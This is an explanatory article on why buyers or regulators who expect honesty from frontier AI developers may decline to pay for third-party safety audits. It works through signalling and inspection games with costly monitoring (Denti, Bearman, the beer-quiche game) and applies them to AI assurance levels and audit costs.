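# Costly third-party audits of AI developers when auditors expect to learn nothing

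## What is being audited, and why might checking seem pointless?

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish safety claims, for example that a model gives no real help to someone building a weapon, or that staff ran certain tests before release. Few outsiders can tell whether these claims are true, because the company holds most of the evidence. In an AI audit, an independent party examines that evidence and reports on it. Audits cost money, and whether anyone has a reason to pay for one is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

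Suppose five AI developers are each about to release a model, and each publicly claims that its model meets its safety standard. A hospital group wants to buy from one of them and could pay a team of experts perhaps half a million dollars to check the claim. The group's managers have followed the industry for years. They think these companies really do the testing they describe, and they expect the team to confirm this in a few months. If the managers are right, they will buy the same product with or without the report, so it is hard to see why they should pay for it.

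The people running the five developers can follow the same reasoning, and they conclude that no buyer will check. Safety testing is slow and expensive, and a company that skipped half of it could publish the same claim on the same day. The managers' confidence made the check look like a waste, but that confidence depends on testing that nobody is checking.

### What a frontier AI audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring a company's systems and practices against some standard. A third party has to do both, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available.

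This rules out much of what passes for outside checking. An academic who tests a public chatbot sees only what any customer sees. A company's internal audit department sees much more, but it is not independent enough to count, even if it has some freedom from the product teams. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions and variants for particular customers. An auditor can assess the flagship product correctly and still miss a worse problem elsewhere in the company.

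For this puzzle, an audit is a check of a safety claim by an outside party with access to non-public information. The claim has to be specific enough to be false. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, companies' claims about how well their safeguards worked were often vague, which was partly why outsiders mostly measured models and seldom confirmed claims. An auditor can confirm almost nothing about a claim like "Our model is safe" but can check a claim like "We ran these tests on this version before release, and it stayed below this threshold."

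Audits also differ in how thoroughly the auditor investigates. The same authors propose four AI Assurance Levels and give cost estimates that they call loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What can still slip past | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through its programming interface; some internal documents; a few key staff | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
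| 2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of test logs; decision records; staff across several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; training data; records of computing use; any decision the auditor asks about | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
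| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the authors judged level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and considered level 4 not yet feasible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and the authors place this review among the first level 1 audits.

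The hospital's half million buys a level 1 audit, in which the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. Such an auditor may well find mistakes but is unlikely to catch a lie. A buyer who suspects deliberate deception needs at least level 3, which costs several times as much. The cheaper audit is therefore weakest at checking the company's honesty, which is what the puzzle is about.

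### Who pays, who looks and who relies on the report

In the example the hospital group both pays for the audit and relies on the result. In practice different bodies often do these jobs. Accountants usually count three parties: ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, guidance from the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, names the responsible party (whose affairs are in question), the practitioner who examines them, and the users. The standard behind that guidance, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), separately defines an "engaging party", meaning whoever hires the practitioner. For AI it helps to keep four roles apart:

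- the developer, which makes the safety claim;
- the auditor, who checks it;
- the payer, who covers the cost;
- the user of the report, who decides something on the strength of it. This may be a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board.

One body can hold several of these roles. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release with public money, so the state is both auditor and payer, and may also be a user of the findings. An insurer that hired an auditor before agreeing to cover a developer would be both payer and user. More often the developer pays. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations that assess AI are funded by a mix of philanthropy and fees from AI companies, and warn that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they examine may end up rubber-stamping. They favour funding from insurers, a pool administered by a regulator,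 or a levy on the industry, though they admit there is little evidence yet on how well such schemes work. Rules such as the Illinois law and the White House accord also affect who has to hire an auditor.

The split matters because game theory's standard account has one person doing three of these jobs: paying for the inspection, carrying it out and acting on the result. That person can weigh the fee against the value of a better decision. A developer that pays for its own audit already knows much of what the auditor will find, and is paying to influence what other people believe. The auditor collects the fee whether or not the report contains any news. So "the auditor expects to learn nothing" is a reason against auditing only if whoever expects to learn nothing also bears the cost. The hospital case has this feature, so it is the natural place to start.

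### Senders, receivers and what silence means

A game theorist would describe this as a signalling game, in which a sender knows something that matters and a receiver has to act without knowing it. Each developer is a sender, and the hospital group is the receiver. The developer's private information, called its type, is whether its model is dangerous. The developer chooses a message, either publishing the safety claim or staying silent, and the hospital group then decides whether to buy. The game is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

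Suppose every developer publishes the claim, whether or not its model is dangerous, and none would gain by stopping. This is a pooling equilibrium, and buyers learn nothing from the claim. Now suppose publishing it also meant accepting unlimited liability for accidents. Developers with dangerous models might find that too expensive and stay silent, while the others still published. Buyers could then tell which developers had dangerous models by whether they published the claim. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

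In a mixed equilibrium, both sides' choices involve chance. On trams, for example, if every passenger paid, the operator would be wasting money on ticket inspectors and would withdraw them. Passengers would notice and stop paying, and the inspectors would come back. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector prefers to inspect only violators, while the other side prefers to comply only when inspected. These preferences rule out any fixed pattern, but a pattern in which both sides are unpredictable can hold. In the audit case, buyers would check some developers at random, and most developers, though not all, would keep their promises.

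Receivers also need a way to revise their beliefs when a message arrives, and they use Bayes' rule for this. If 5 of 100 developers have an unsafe model and all 100 publish the claim, a buyer who reads one of these claims still faces a 5 in 100 chance that the model is unsafe. If the 95 safe developers publish and only 3 of the unsafe ones do, 3 of the 98 claims are false, so the chance drops to about 3 in 100. In that case, any developer that stays silent certainly has an unsafe model.

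If one developer unexpectedly says nothing in the case where all 100 are expected to publish, the buyer wants to know what share of silent developers are unsafe. But the expected number of silent developers was zero, so there are no cases to count and Bayes' rule gives no answer. Game theorists call such a surprise an off-path event. The buyer might take the silence as a confession, but the company might instead be unusually scrupulous and unwilling to claim what it cannot prove. The expected pattern of behaviour does not settle which reading is right. This matters because fear of the first reading may be what keeps all 100 publishing. A bad audit report on a developer that everyone was certain had behaved well is also an off-path event.

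A lecture on signalling from MIT OpenCourseWare lists several ways theorists have tried to get around this, two of which bear on audits. One is to assume that the receiver sees the message through some noise, so that no observation is ever a complete surprise. The other is to assume that the receiver must pay to see the message.

### The two halves of the puzzle

The hospital managers' reasoning becomes a general argument once looking has a price. *Costly monitoring in signaling games* (Denti, 2021) shows that a receiver who is already sure what the sender did will not pay to observe it, however low the price. But a buyer may be certain that a developer ran every test it promised and still think there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. That buyer would learn nothing from auditing the developer's conduct, though it might learn a lot from new tests on the model.

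The second half of the problem is how the absence of checks affects developers. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2014), in *Signaling with Costly Acquisition of Signals*, give a hiring example that carries over well. An employer is hiring a worker from abroad, who has attended either a good school or a bad one. The good school costs any worker twice as much as the bad one, and either school costs a less productive worker twice what it costs a more productive one. In an ordinary signalling game, the employer could therefore infer a worker's productivity from their choice of school. But this employer cannot tell the two schools apart without paying. If the employer does not pay, every worker picks the bad school, since nobody will notice the difference. And if every worker picks the bad school, the employer has nothing to learn by paying.

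Even if every worker attends the good school and the employer trusts them without checking, this arrangement won't last, because each worker can save money by switching to the cheap school and the employer will never know. The hospital managers believed they were dealing with the equivalent in AI, an industry where every developer does careful safety work. One conscientious worker can't fix the problem by choosing the better school, because an employer who doesn't check won't notice. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem among AI developers, where the responsible ones have higher safety costs and less cautious rivals can make similar claims for less.

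If people are expected to be honest, there is no reason to check them, and without checks they have one less reason to be honest. AI developers have other reasons, such as their own consciences and the risk of lawsuits and leaks, which the hiring example leaves out.

The two halves alone do not determine the outcome. In Bilancini and Boncinelli's model, the careless outcome is stable because an employer who expects everyone to choose the cheap school learns nothing by checking. It is unstable in von Stengel's inspection game because an inspector who expects a violation wants to catch it. The hospital group could be in either position. It has no use for an audit if it expects every developer to cut corners and would buy the same product regardless. But if catching a developer cutting corners would let it avoid a dangerous purchase, it has a reason to pay for some audits.

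## Why would a rational auditor refuse to pay for a check?

So far the hospital group has had two options, a full audit or none. Adding narrower, cheaper checks does not solve the puzzle. In Denti's model, the receiver can buy a check of any size, from a glance to a full investigation, but a receiver who is sure what the sender did still buys none.

Denti calls the sender Ann and the receiver Bob. The game runs in a fixed order:

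1. Chance settles Ann's type.
2. Ann learns her type and acts.
3. Bob, who has seen neither the type nor the act, chooses a check and pays for it.
4. The check produces a result.
5. Bob sees the result and responds.
6. Both collect their payoffs, and the price of the check comes off Bob's.

Bob pays at step 3, before he knows what he will find, so he can judge the check only by which results he thinks are possible and how likely he thinks each one is. If none of them would change his response, the check is worth nothing to him.

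A check is a table of probabilities that gives the chance of each result for every combination of type and act. For example, a check with two possible results, flag or no flag, might flag a skipped test 80% of the time and wrongly flag a completed one 10% of the time. In the model, Bob can investigate Ann's type as well as her act, but the examples below check only the act. For the hospital group, that means finding out whether developers ran their tests, rather than running new ones.

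### What information costs

Denti makes two assumptions. First, if a check is available, every less informative version of it is too. Second, a check that is at least as informative as another costs at least as much, and a strictly more informative check costs strictly more.

"Less informative" has an exact meaning here, which comes from the statistician David Blackwell. One report is less informative than another if a clerk could produce it from the other without looking at the facts again, but could not do the reverse. Suppose an auditor grades a developer's testing as "complete", "cut short" or "forged". A clerk could change every "forged" to "cut short", but nobody could tell from the resulting two-grade report which grades had been changed. Under the two assumptions, then, the two-grade report is available to buy and costs less than the original. Many pairs of checks can't be ranked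 this way. Staff interviews and computing logs, for example, each contain information the other lacks, so either could cost more.

In *Lecture 3* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) calls a similar condition "no free information". Ordinary signalling games violate it, because the receiver sees the sender's act whether he wants to or not and can't save money by ignoring it.

The price also doesn't depend on what Bob already believes. Denti's assumption fits audits better than the most common models of "rational inattention" do, because auditors charge for their time, and a confident client pays the same daily rate as a suspicious one. In those models, the cost of information is the amount of uncertainty it is expected to remove, so a check on something Bob was already sure about would be free, and the puzzle would disappear.

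### The results Bob will not pay for

Suppose Bob thinks that some developers complete their tests and others cut them short, but that nobody forges results. He can buy the three-grade report or the cheaper two-grade one. In every case he considers possible, both reports contain the same grade and lead him to the same decision, so he buys the cheaper one.

This is the reasoning behind Lemma 1 in Denti's paper. If Bob has chosen his check well, he already gave some chance to every result it could produce, whatever Ann does. The proof takes any check that breaks this rule and merges the unexpected result into an expected one. Bob makes the same decisions as long as Ann behaves as expected, so the merged check serves him equally well.

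The proof still has to show that the merged check costs strictly less than the original. Denti imagines someone who is unsure whether Ann behaved as expected and can bet on it. That person would win more with the original check, so the original contains strictly more information and costs strictly more. Bob would never place such a bet, so he has no reason to pay for information that would help him win it.

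Bob saved money by buying a report that cannot show forgery, even though forgery is possible. If a developer does forge its results, the report lists them under "cut short", and Bob suspects nothing worse.

When Bob expects the same act from every type, as in a pooling equilibrium, checking the act has no value to him. Suppose buying from a developer that skipped its tests would cost the hospital group $100 million, and a $500,000 audit would always catch the omission. If the chance of skipped tests is 1%, the audit saves $1 million on average, twice its fee. If the chance is zero, the audit saves nothing, and the managers should refuse it at any price.

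The argument therefore holds only if the chance is exactly zero, and few real buyers are that certain about anything. In the theory, this certainty comes from the definition of equilibrium. Each side correctly predicts how the other will play, so if all types of sender do the same thing, the receiver knows it.

### Why Bob's beliefs about surprises stop mattering

Bearman's *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) summarises the argument by saying that such a receiver will never pay "regardless of his off-path beliefs". Off-path beliefs are what the receiver concludes when something unexpected happens, as with the silent developer, and in ordinary signalling games they can sustain a whole equilibrium.

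Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, describe how the receiver's reactions to unexpected messages work as threats. Under the loosest standard, basic Nash equilibrium, the receiver can threaten to "blow up the world" if an unexpected message arrives. The message never arrives, so the receiver never has to carry out the threat. A stricter standard requires every response to make sense under some belief. That rules out blowing up the world, but the receiver can still threaten "with beliefs", by assuming that any unexpected message comes from the worst type of sender. Theorists have proposed many further rules about which beliefs are reasonable after an unexpected message, and in ordinary signalling games different rules can rule out different equilibria.

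Theorem 1 in Denti's paper shows that when observation is costly, each of these rules allows exactly the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium, provided the rule meets three mild conditions: it must always permit at least one belief, agree with Bayes' rule wherever Bayes' rule applies, and not depend on what Bob would do after results that his check can never produce.

Any equilibrium that passes a stricter standard is also a Nash equilibrium, which proves half of the claim. The other half starts from any Nash equilibrium. By Lemma 1, every result Bob's check can produce has some chance of appearing when Ann behaves as expected. Bayes' rule therefore determines what he believes after each one, and he must already be responding as well as he can, or he could improve his plan. For results the check cannot produce, Denti rewrites Bob's plan so that he does whatever the stricter standard requires.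 The equilibrium now passes that standard, and both players behave as before, because those results can't occur even if Ann does something unexpected.

The hospital managers don't have to decide in advance how to interpret an audit that contradicts everything they believed, because they would never have bought an audit that could do so. This assumes they can order a cheaper report that leaves out the surprising part. An auditor who opens the test logs will probably notice a forgery whether or not the client paid to check for one, and Theorem 1 can fail if Bob must choose between seeing everything and seeing nothing. But the simpler argument still holds, because Bob won't pay to see what Ann did if he is already certain of it.

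The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. Denti's web page, whose newest entries date from 2023, lists it as a working paper from March 2021, and Wolitzky's 2024 lecture still cites the 2021 version. A 2023 working paper by Denti and Doron Ravid extends the approach to games in general. As Wolitzky explains it, no player pays to tell apart two results that call for the same response.

### Beer, quiche and an expensive roommate

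*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) is the source of the standard test case for ideas about off-path beliefs. Ann is surly with probability 90% and a wimp with probability 10%, and only she knows which. She has beer or quiche for breakfast, and Bob then decides whether to challenge her to a duel. Ann gets 1 for having her favourite breakfast (beer if she is surly, quiche if she is a wimp) and 2 for avoiding a duel. Bob gets 1 if he challenges her when she is a wimp or doesn't challenge her when she is surly.

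| Ann's type and breakfast | Bob duels | Bob does not duel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surly, beer | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 3, Bob 1 |
| Surly, quiche | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 2, Bob 1 |
| Wimp, beer | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 2, Bob 0 |
| Wimp, quiche | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 3, Bob 0 |

If Bob sees the breakfast for free, the game has two pooling equilibria. In one, both types have beer, so Bob learns nothing from seeing it. He still thinks Ann is 90% likely to be surly and leaves her alone, which earns him 0.9 on average, while a duel would earn him 0.1. The surly type gets 3 and the wimp gets 2. The wimp would get 3 if she could have quiche without a duel, but Bob would respond to quiche with a duel at least half the time, so she would get 2 or less on average.

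In the other equilibrium both types have quiche. The wimp gets 3 and the surly type settles for 2, because Bob would respond to beer with a duel at least half the time. He would do that only if he thought a beer drinker was at least as likely to be a wimp as not. That belief is odd, since the wimp is already getting the most she can and has no reason to switch. Cho and Kreps rejected the equilibrium for this reason, using a rule they named the intuitive criterion. But Bayes' rule doesn't constrain Bob's belief about beer drinkers, because nobody drinks beer in this equilibrium.

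Now suppose that Bob can find out what Ann ate only by bribing her roommate. If both types have quiche in equilibrium, Bob expects to learn nothing from the bribe, so he doesn't pay it. He then can't challenge only beer drinkers. If he challenged Ann without knowing what she ate, he would face a surly opponent nine times out of ten, so he leaves her alone. The surly type therefore switches to beer and gets 3 instead of 2. The equilibrium fails even if the bribe is one cent, because it depends on Bob's threat to duel beer drinkers, and he has no reason to pay to identify them.

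Denti also rules out a weaker version, in which the surly type has quiche only some of the time, so that Bob has something to find out. The surly type gives up a payoff of 1 by having quiche, so she does it only if it lowers her chance of a duel by at least 50 percentage points. The wimp dislikes duels just as much and also prefers quiche, so she always has it. Only surly types would then drink beer, yet Bob would duel beer drinkers more often than quiche eaters.

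Suppose the surly type has beer half the time, and Bob's check leads him to duel 60% of beer drinkers and 10% of quiche eaters. If they played 100 times, Ann would be a wimp in 10 games and surly in 90. Bob would duel 1 of the 10 wimps, 4.5 of the 45 surly quiche eaters and 27 of the 45 beer drinkers. Only 1 of his 32.5 duels would be against a wimp. He would do better to ignore the check, so he has no reason to buy it.

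Therefore, the surly type has beer in every equilibrium with costly observation. If the price is high, each type has her favourite breakfast and Bob doesn't look, because even a perfect look would only raise his chance of being right from 90% to 100%, which is worth 0.1 to him. If the price is low, the wimp sometimes has quiche and Bob sometimes finds out, but play stays close to the equilibrium in which everyone has beer.

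The collapse doesn't hurt Bob, who gets 0.9 before and after, but it can cost a receiver a good deal in other games. Denti gives the example of a lawsuit game borrowed from Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel. A defendant offers the plaintiff either 3 or 5 to avoid a trial. One defendant in ten is guilty. A trial costs a guilty defendant 11 and an innocent one 6, and the plaintiff wins 5 if the defendant is guilty and nothing otherwise. If reading the offer is free, there is an equilibrium in which everyone offers 5, because the plaintiff would treat an offer of 3 as a sign of guilt and go to court. If the plaintiff has to pay anything to read the offer, that equilibrium disappears. A plaintiff who is sure that every offer is 5 would accept without reading it, so defendants would offer 3 instead. The equilibrium in which everyone offers 3 survives, and it leaves the plaintiff 2 worse off.

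A hospital group that is certain every developer does full testing is in the plaintiff's position.

The effect doesn't require Ann to have a secret type. Morgan and Vardy (2013) studied games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, such as a firm that sets its output before a rival does. A leader can often profit from committing first, but if the follower has to pay even a little to see the leader's move, payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. Morgan and Vardy also found that committing first becomes valuable again if players aren't fully rational, for instance if they can make mistakes, because someone who thinks the other side might slip has a reason to look. AI developers certainly make mistakes, and a buyer who expects a few of them doesn't have the perfect certainty that the theory assumes.

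### When the default response is already a deterrent

Pooling can occur without an observer. In a second game from Denti, Ann's type is high or low with equal probability. She chooses left or right, and Bob chooses up or down.

| Ann's type and move | Bob goes up | Bob goes down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High, left | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |
| High, right | Ann 2, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Low, left | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |
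| Low, right | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

Suppose both types go left. Bob's best response to left is down, whichever type he faces, so he goes down without observing the move. The low type never gains by going right. The high type would gain if Bob answered with up, but he doesn't see her move and still goes down, so she would get 0 instead of 1. She therefore stays left, and this equilibrium holds at any price of observation.

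In the breakfast game, Bob's default was to leave Ann alone, which is what a surly type who wanted beer was hoping for. Here, his default makes going right a bad idea, so he doesn't have to do anything different to deter it.

This arrangement leaves the high type worse off, because a default that deters everyone also deters people Bob would have been happy to accept. When observation is free, the same game has another equilibrium, in which the high type goes right, the low type goes left and Bob responds correctly to each. The high type then gets 2 instead of 1, and Bob still gets 1.

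A regulator that refuses every release without proof of safety is in a similar position. A developer gains nothing by making a false claim, because a claim alone never wins approval. The regulator therefore doesn't need an audit to deter false claims, but it also blocks every safe model whose developer can't prove that it is safe.

In Denti's game, down is also Bob's best choice when he hasn't looked, but refusal may not be the regulator's best choice when a model hasn't been audited. Suppose 5 of every 100 models submitted are unsafe, approving an unsafe model does 1,000 units of harm, and blocking a safe one wastes 100. Approving all 100 unchecked leads to a loss of 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, while refusing them all leads to a loss of 95 × 100 = 9,500. A regulator free to choose would approve them, and developers who knew this would not fear refusal. With these losses, refusing everything is better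 only if more than one model in eleven is unsafe. Below that level, a law or something else besides the regulator's own judgement has to keep refusal as the default. If a law did so, developers with safe models would have a reason to pay for audits, since an audit could supply the proof they need for approval.

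## Can some checking survive if it is cheap enough?

In the breakfast game, "everyone has beer" is no longer an exact equilibrium once Bob has to bribe the roommate. He won't pay to confirm what he already expects, so the wimp can safely switch to quiche. But if the bribe is small, "every wimp has quiche" isn't an equilibrium either. Bob would then pay to look, because he would learn exactly whom to challenge, and the wimp would do better by going back to beer.

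That leaves a mixed equilibrium, like the one between tram passengers and ticket inspectors. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* calculates how often Bob looks and how often the wimp has quiche. It also gives a general condition under which a pooling outcome remains, at least approximately, when the cost of looking is small.

### How often Bob looks and how often the wimp strays

Bearman lets Bob either pay a price c and learn exactly what Ann had, or pay nothing and learn nothing. If Ann is the surly type, she always has beer. Bob challenges her only if he looks and sees that she had quiche.

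Let x be the chance that Bob looks. A wimp who has beer gets 2 for certain. If she has quiche, she gets 3 when Bob doesn't look and 1 when he does, for an average of 3 − 2x. She is willing to vary her breakfast only if 3 − 2x = 2, so x must be 1/2.

Let d be the chance that a wimp has quiche. Bob gets 0.9 on average by leaving everyone alone. Looking costs him c and earns him an extra 1 if it exposes a wimp, which happens with probability 0.1 × d. He is willing to look some of the time, but not always, only if the expected gain equals the cost. That requires 0.1 × d = c, so d = 10c.

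Suppose the bribe is 0.01 and they play 1,000 times. Ann is a wimp in 100 games and has quiche in 10 of them. Bob looks in 500 games. He pays 5 in bribes and earns 5 by catching 5 wimps, so he breaks even.

| Price of looking | How often Bob looks | Wimps who have quiche | Games in which Ann has quiche |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
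| Above 0.1 | Never | 100% | 10% |

When the cost of looking is below 0.1, the last column equals that cost. Catching a wimp is worth 1 to Bob, so looking at a cost of 0.01 is worthwhile only if he would catch one in at least one game in a hundred. Above 0.1, looking costs more than he could expect to gain from it, so he stops looking.

In the solved example, Bob looks half the time at every price below 0.1, although Bearman's introduction describes looking as becoming rarer as the price rises. How often he looks has to balance the wimp's temptation against her fear of a duel, and neither depends on what he pays the roommate. A cheaper bribe therefore leads to less quiche but doesn't make Bob look more often.

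Bob looks exactly half the time, even though he breaks even either way, because no other rate would last. If he looked only 40% of the time, quiche would give the wimp 2.2 on average, so every wimp would have it and Bob would want to look every time. If he looked 60% of the time, quiche would give her 1.8, so no wimp would have it and he would want to stop looking. No individual Bob has to toss a coin, since in a large population half the Bobs could always look while the other half never did.

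Bob gets 0.9 no matter how much looking costs, because the bribes use up everything he gains from catching wimps. The wimp gets 2 when looking is cheap and 3 when it is too expensive.

### The same calculation for a buyer of AI models

Bob cares about Ann's breakfast only as a clue to whether she is a wimp. A hospital group cares directly about whether a developer skipped its tests, so it gets more out of cheap checks than Bob does.

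Suppose 1 developer in 20 would skip its tests if it expected no audit, while the other 19 always run them. As before, an audit costs $500,000 and always catches skipped tests, and buying from a developer that skipped its tests costs the group $100 million. Also suppose the group would buy without an audit if it had to, and a high enough chance of an audit would deter the tempted developers. An audit breaks even when 0.5% of all developers skip their tests, so in equilibrium each tempted developer skips them one time in ten.

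The group then loses an average of $500,000 per purchase, either as the audit fee or as 0.5% of $100 million. Without audits, all the tempted developers would skip their tests and the average loss would be $5 million, which is also the highest fee at which auditing could make sense. Halving the fee to $250,000 would halve the share of developers that skip their tests, to 0.25%.

The share of developers who misbehave can't fall to zero in this example, though, because the group would then have no reason to audit. A buyer acting only in its own interest will tolerate a rate of skipped tests equal to the audit fee divided by the loss an audit prevents.

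### The index

To extend the result beyond the breakfast example, Bearman uses the index, a whole number from topology. If a curve crosses a horizontal line, shifting the curve slightly up or down moves the crossing but can't remove it. If the curve only touches the line from above, lifting it slightly breaks the contact. An upward crossing has index +1, a downward crossing −1 and a touch without a crossing 0.

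At an equilibrium, nobody wants to change strategy. Equilibria are like the points where the curve meets the line, and a small change in payoffs is like a slight shift of the curve. If an equilibrium's index isn't zero, any sufficiently small change in payoffs leaves some equilibrium close to the old one.

The index belongs to a connected set of equilibria, called a component. When everyone has beer and Bob sees breakfast for free, he could plan to duel a quiche eater with any probability from one half to one. Each plan gives a different equilibrium, but these equilibria form an unbroken line and all lead to the same outcome, since nobody has quiche. Klaus Ritzberger calculated in 1994 that this component has index +1. The component in which everyone has quiche has index 0.

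Bearman's theorem covers "generic" signalling games, those in which every component leads to a single outcome. This excludes games with coincidental ties, such as one where Bob is indifferent between all his responses whatever Ann does. If there are finitely many types, messages and responses, almost any other choice of payoffs qualifies.

### Why a non-zero index is enough

The proof starts with the case where looking is free. In the breakfast game, Bob then has six plans. Four involve looking, one for each combination of responses to beer and quiche. The other two are to duel without looking and to leave Ann alone without looking. Because looking is free, each of these two has the same result as looking and then responding that way whatever Ann ate. They are therefore copies of plans Bob already had in the ordinary game, where he sees breakfast automatically. Adding copies doesn't change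 the index, so a component that had a non-zero index in the ordinary game still has one.

Raising the cost of looking from zero to c lowers Bob's payoff by c under every plan that involves looking and changes nothing else. If c is small, the non-zero index guarantees an equilibrium close to the original component. Similar strategies lead to similar outcomes, so Ann and Bob also act much as they did before.

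As printed, Theorem 1 guarantees this for at least one outcome of each game. The rest of the paper claims it for every component with a non-zero index. That does follow, by the standard result that copies leave the index unchanged. The theorem doesn't specify how small the price has to be, so the limit of 0.1 for the breakfast game comes from solving that game directly.

To measure how close the outcomes are in the breakfast game, one can list the probability of every combination of type, breakfast and response when looking is free, do the same when looking is costly, and calculate the distance between the two lists.

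- The surly type has beer and avoids a duel with probability 0.9 in both cases.
- The wimp has beer and avoids a duel with probability 0.1 before and 0.1 − c after.
- The wimp has quiche with probability 0 before and c after. Half of that time she has to fight a duel and half of the time she doesn't, so each of these outcomes has probability c/2.

The distance is the square root of c² + c²/4 + c²/4, or about 1.22c. The paper gives 11.1c because at this step it mistakenly has the surly type eating quiche as well, which contradicts the strategies it has just derived. The theorem is unaffected, since either distance shrinks to zero as c does, but the printed figure overstates the equilibrium's distance from everyone choosing beer by a factor of about nine.

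### Some outcomes survive with an index of zero

A non-zero index guarantees survival, but Bearman notes, without giving an example, that some pooling equilibria with a zero index survive too. Denti's game of left and right has one. In its separating equilibrium, the high type goes right, the low type goes left, and any player who changed strategy would do worse. Such an equilibrium always has index +1. The indices of all the components in a finite game add up to +1, so this game's only other component, in which both types go left, must have index zero.

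Yet this pooling equilibrium survives however much looking costs, because Bob's default response already deters the high type. Whether a component with index zero survives depends on the direction of the push. Lifting the curve off the line removes the contact, but pushing it down turns the touch into two crossings. Here the cost of looking pushes in the direction that lets the equilibrium survive.

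So we can't conclude from a zero index that the quiche equilibrium fails. That conclusion still requires Denti's argument that only surly types would ever have beer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee any checking, either. It guarantees an outcome close to the old one, and in the game of left and right that outcome requires no looking. In the breakfast game the outcome does require looking, since wimps have beer only because they fear that Bob might catch them with quiche.

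### Denti reaches the same verdict

Bearman presents the paper as a complement to Denti's, and the two agree completely on the breakfast game. They can easily seem opposed because one shows that a receiver who expects pooling never checks if checking is costly, while the other shows that some pooling survives when checking is costly. Denti had already found that in the breakfast game, as the cost of checking shrinks towards zero, the beer equilibrium remains and the quiche equilibrium disappears.

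Denti's test starts from an equilibrium of the ordinary game, in which Bob sees everything for free. The equilibrium passes if, however strictly one defines "tiny" and "close", at least one list of tiny prices for checks leads to play close to it. Bearman's theorem covers every price below some limit, not just one suitable list of prices. It also requires Bob to buy a perfect look or none, while Denti lets him buy a partial check.

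If Bob can make partial checks, he doesn't have to randomise whether to check. In Denti's example, the wimp has quiche with a small probability δ. Bob runs the same weak check every time, and it leads him to duel a quiche eater with probability 1/2 + δ² and a beer drinker with probability δ². If δ is 1% and they play a million times, Bob fights about 600 duels, about 510 of them against wimps, so he is right to duel when the check leads him to.

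For the wimp, a weak check every time is much the same as a perfect check half the time, because either way quiche leads to a duel about half the time. Similarly, a buyer could audit every developer lightly or half of them thoroughly. But a light audit would have to catch half the offenders to deter as effectively, and the cheapest AI audits are poor at detecting what a developer deliberately conceals.

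The two papers are compatible because they describe slightly different situations. Bob won't pay if he is certain that Ann had beer. In the equilibrium that survives, he is only nearly certain, and removing his remaining doubt is worth exactly what he pays to check.

Denti also compared this test with Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion and found that neither is stricter overall. In the game of left and right, pooling on left survives costly observation but fails the intuitive criterion, because Bob would have to suspect that a move to the right came from the low type, even though that move can only hurt her. In the lawsuit game, the equilibrium in which every defendant offers 5 passes the intuitive criterion but disappears if reading the offer costs anything.

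A threat that wouldn't be credible if observation were free can even become credible when observation is costly. Denti changed the game of left and right so that Bob always prefers up after seeing right, whichever type he faces. If he sees Ann's move for free, he can't credibly threaten to go down after right. But if he has to pay to see it and expects left, he doesn't look, and he goes down whatever she does. Ann therefore stays left to avoid a response that Bob would never choose if he knew she had gone right.

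Every signalling game has at least one Nash equilibrium that passes Denti's test. The paper leaves open whether at least one of these is always a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a stricter standard that would rule out Bob's behaviour in the last example.

### Firms that want to be watched

Bearman took the idea of using the index from an older debate about leaders and followers, such as a firm that sets its output before a rival does. Vardy (2004) studied what happens when the rival has to pay to see that output, in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) summarise the findings in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. If neither firm randomises, the leader loses the whole advantage of committing first, however small the fee. But when the fee is small, there is also a mixed equilibrium that preserves the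 advantage in full.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example of two firms can show how this works. Each cell gives the leader's profit and then the follower's.

| Leader's output | Follower's output is normal | Follower's output is low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| High | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower sees the leader's output for free, the leader chooses high output, the follower cuts back, and the leader earns 7. If the follower can't see it, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does, so both choose normal output and earn 6 each.

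Suppose the follower can pay 0.02 to look at the leader's output. In the mixed equilibrium, the leader chooses high output 99% of the time. The follower looks 75% of the time and keeps its own output low when it doesn't look. High output earns the leader 7. Normal output earns 6 if the follower looks and 10 if it doesn't, which also averages 7. Looking raises the follower's profit by 2 when it finds normal output, which happens 1% of the time, so the average gain equals the 0.02 it pays. Without the leader's occasional lapses, the follower would have no reason to pay, just as Bob would have none without the wimp's.

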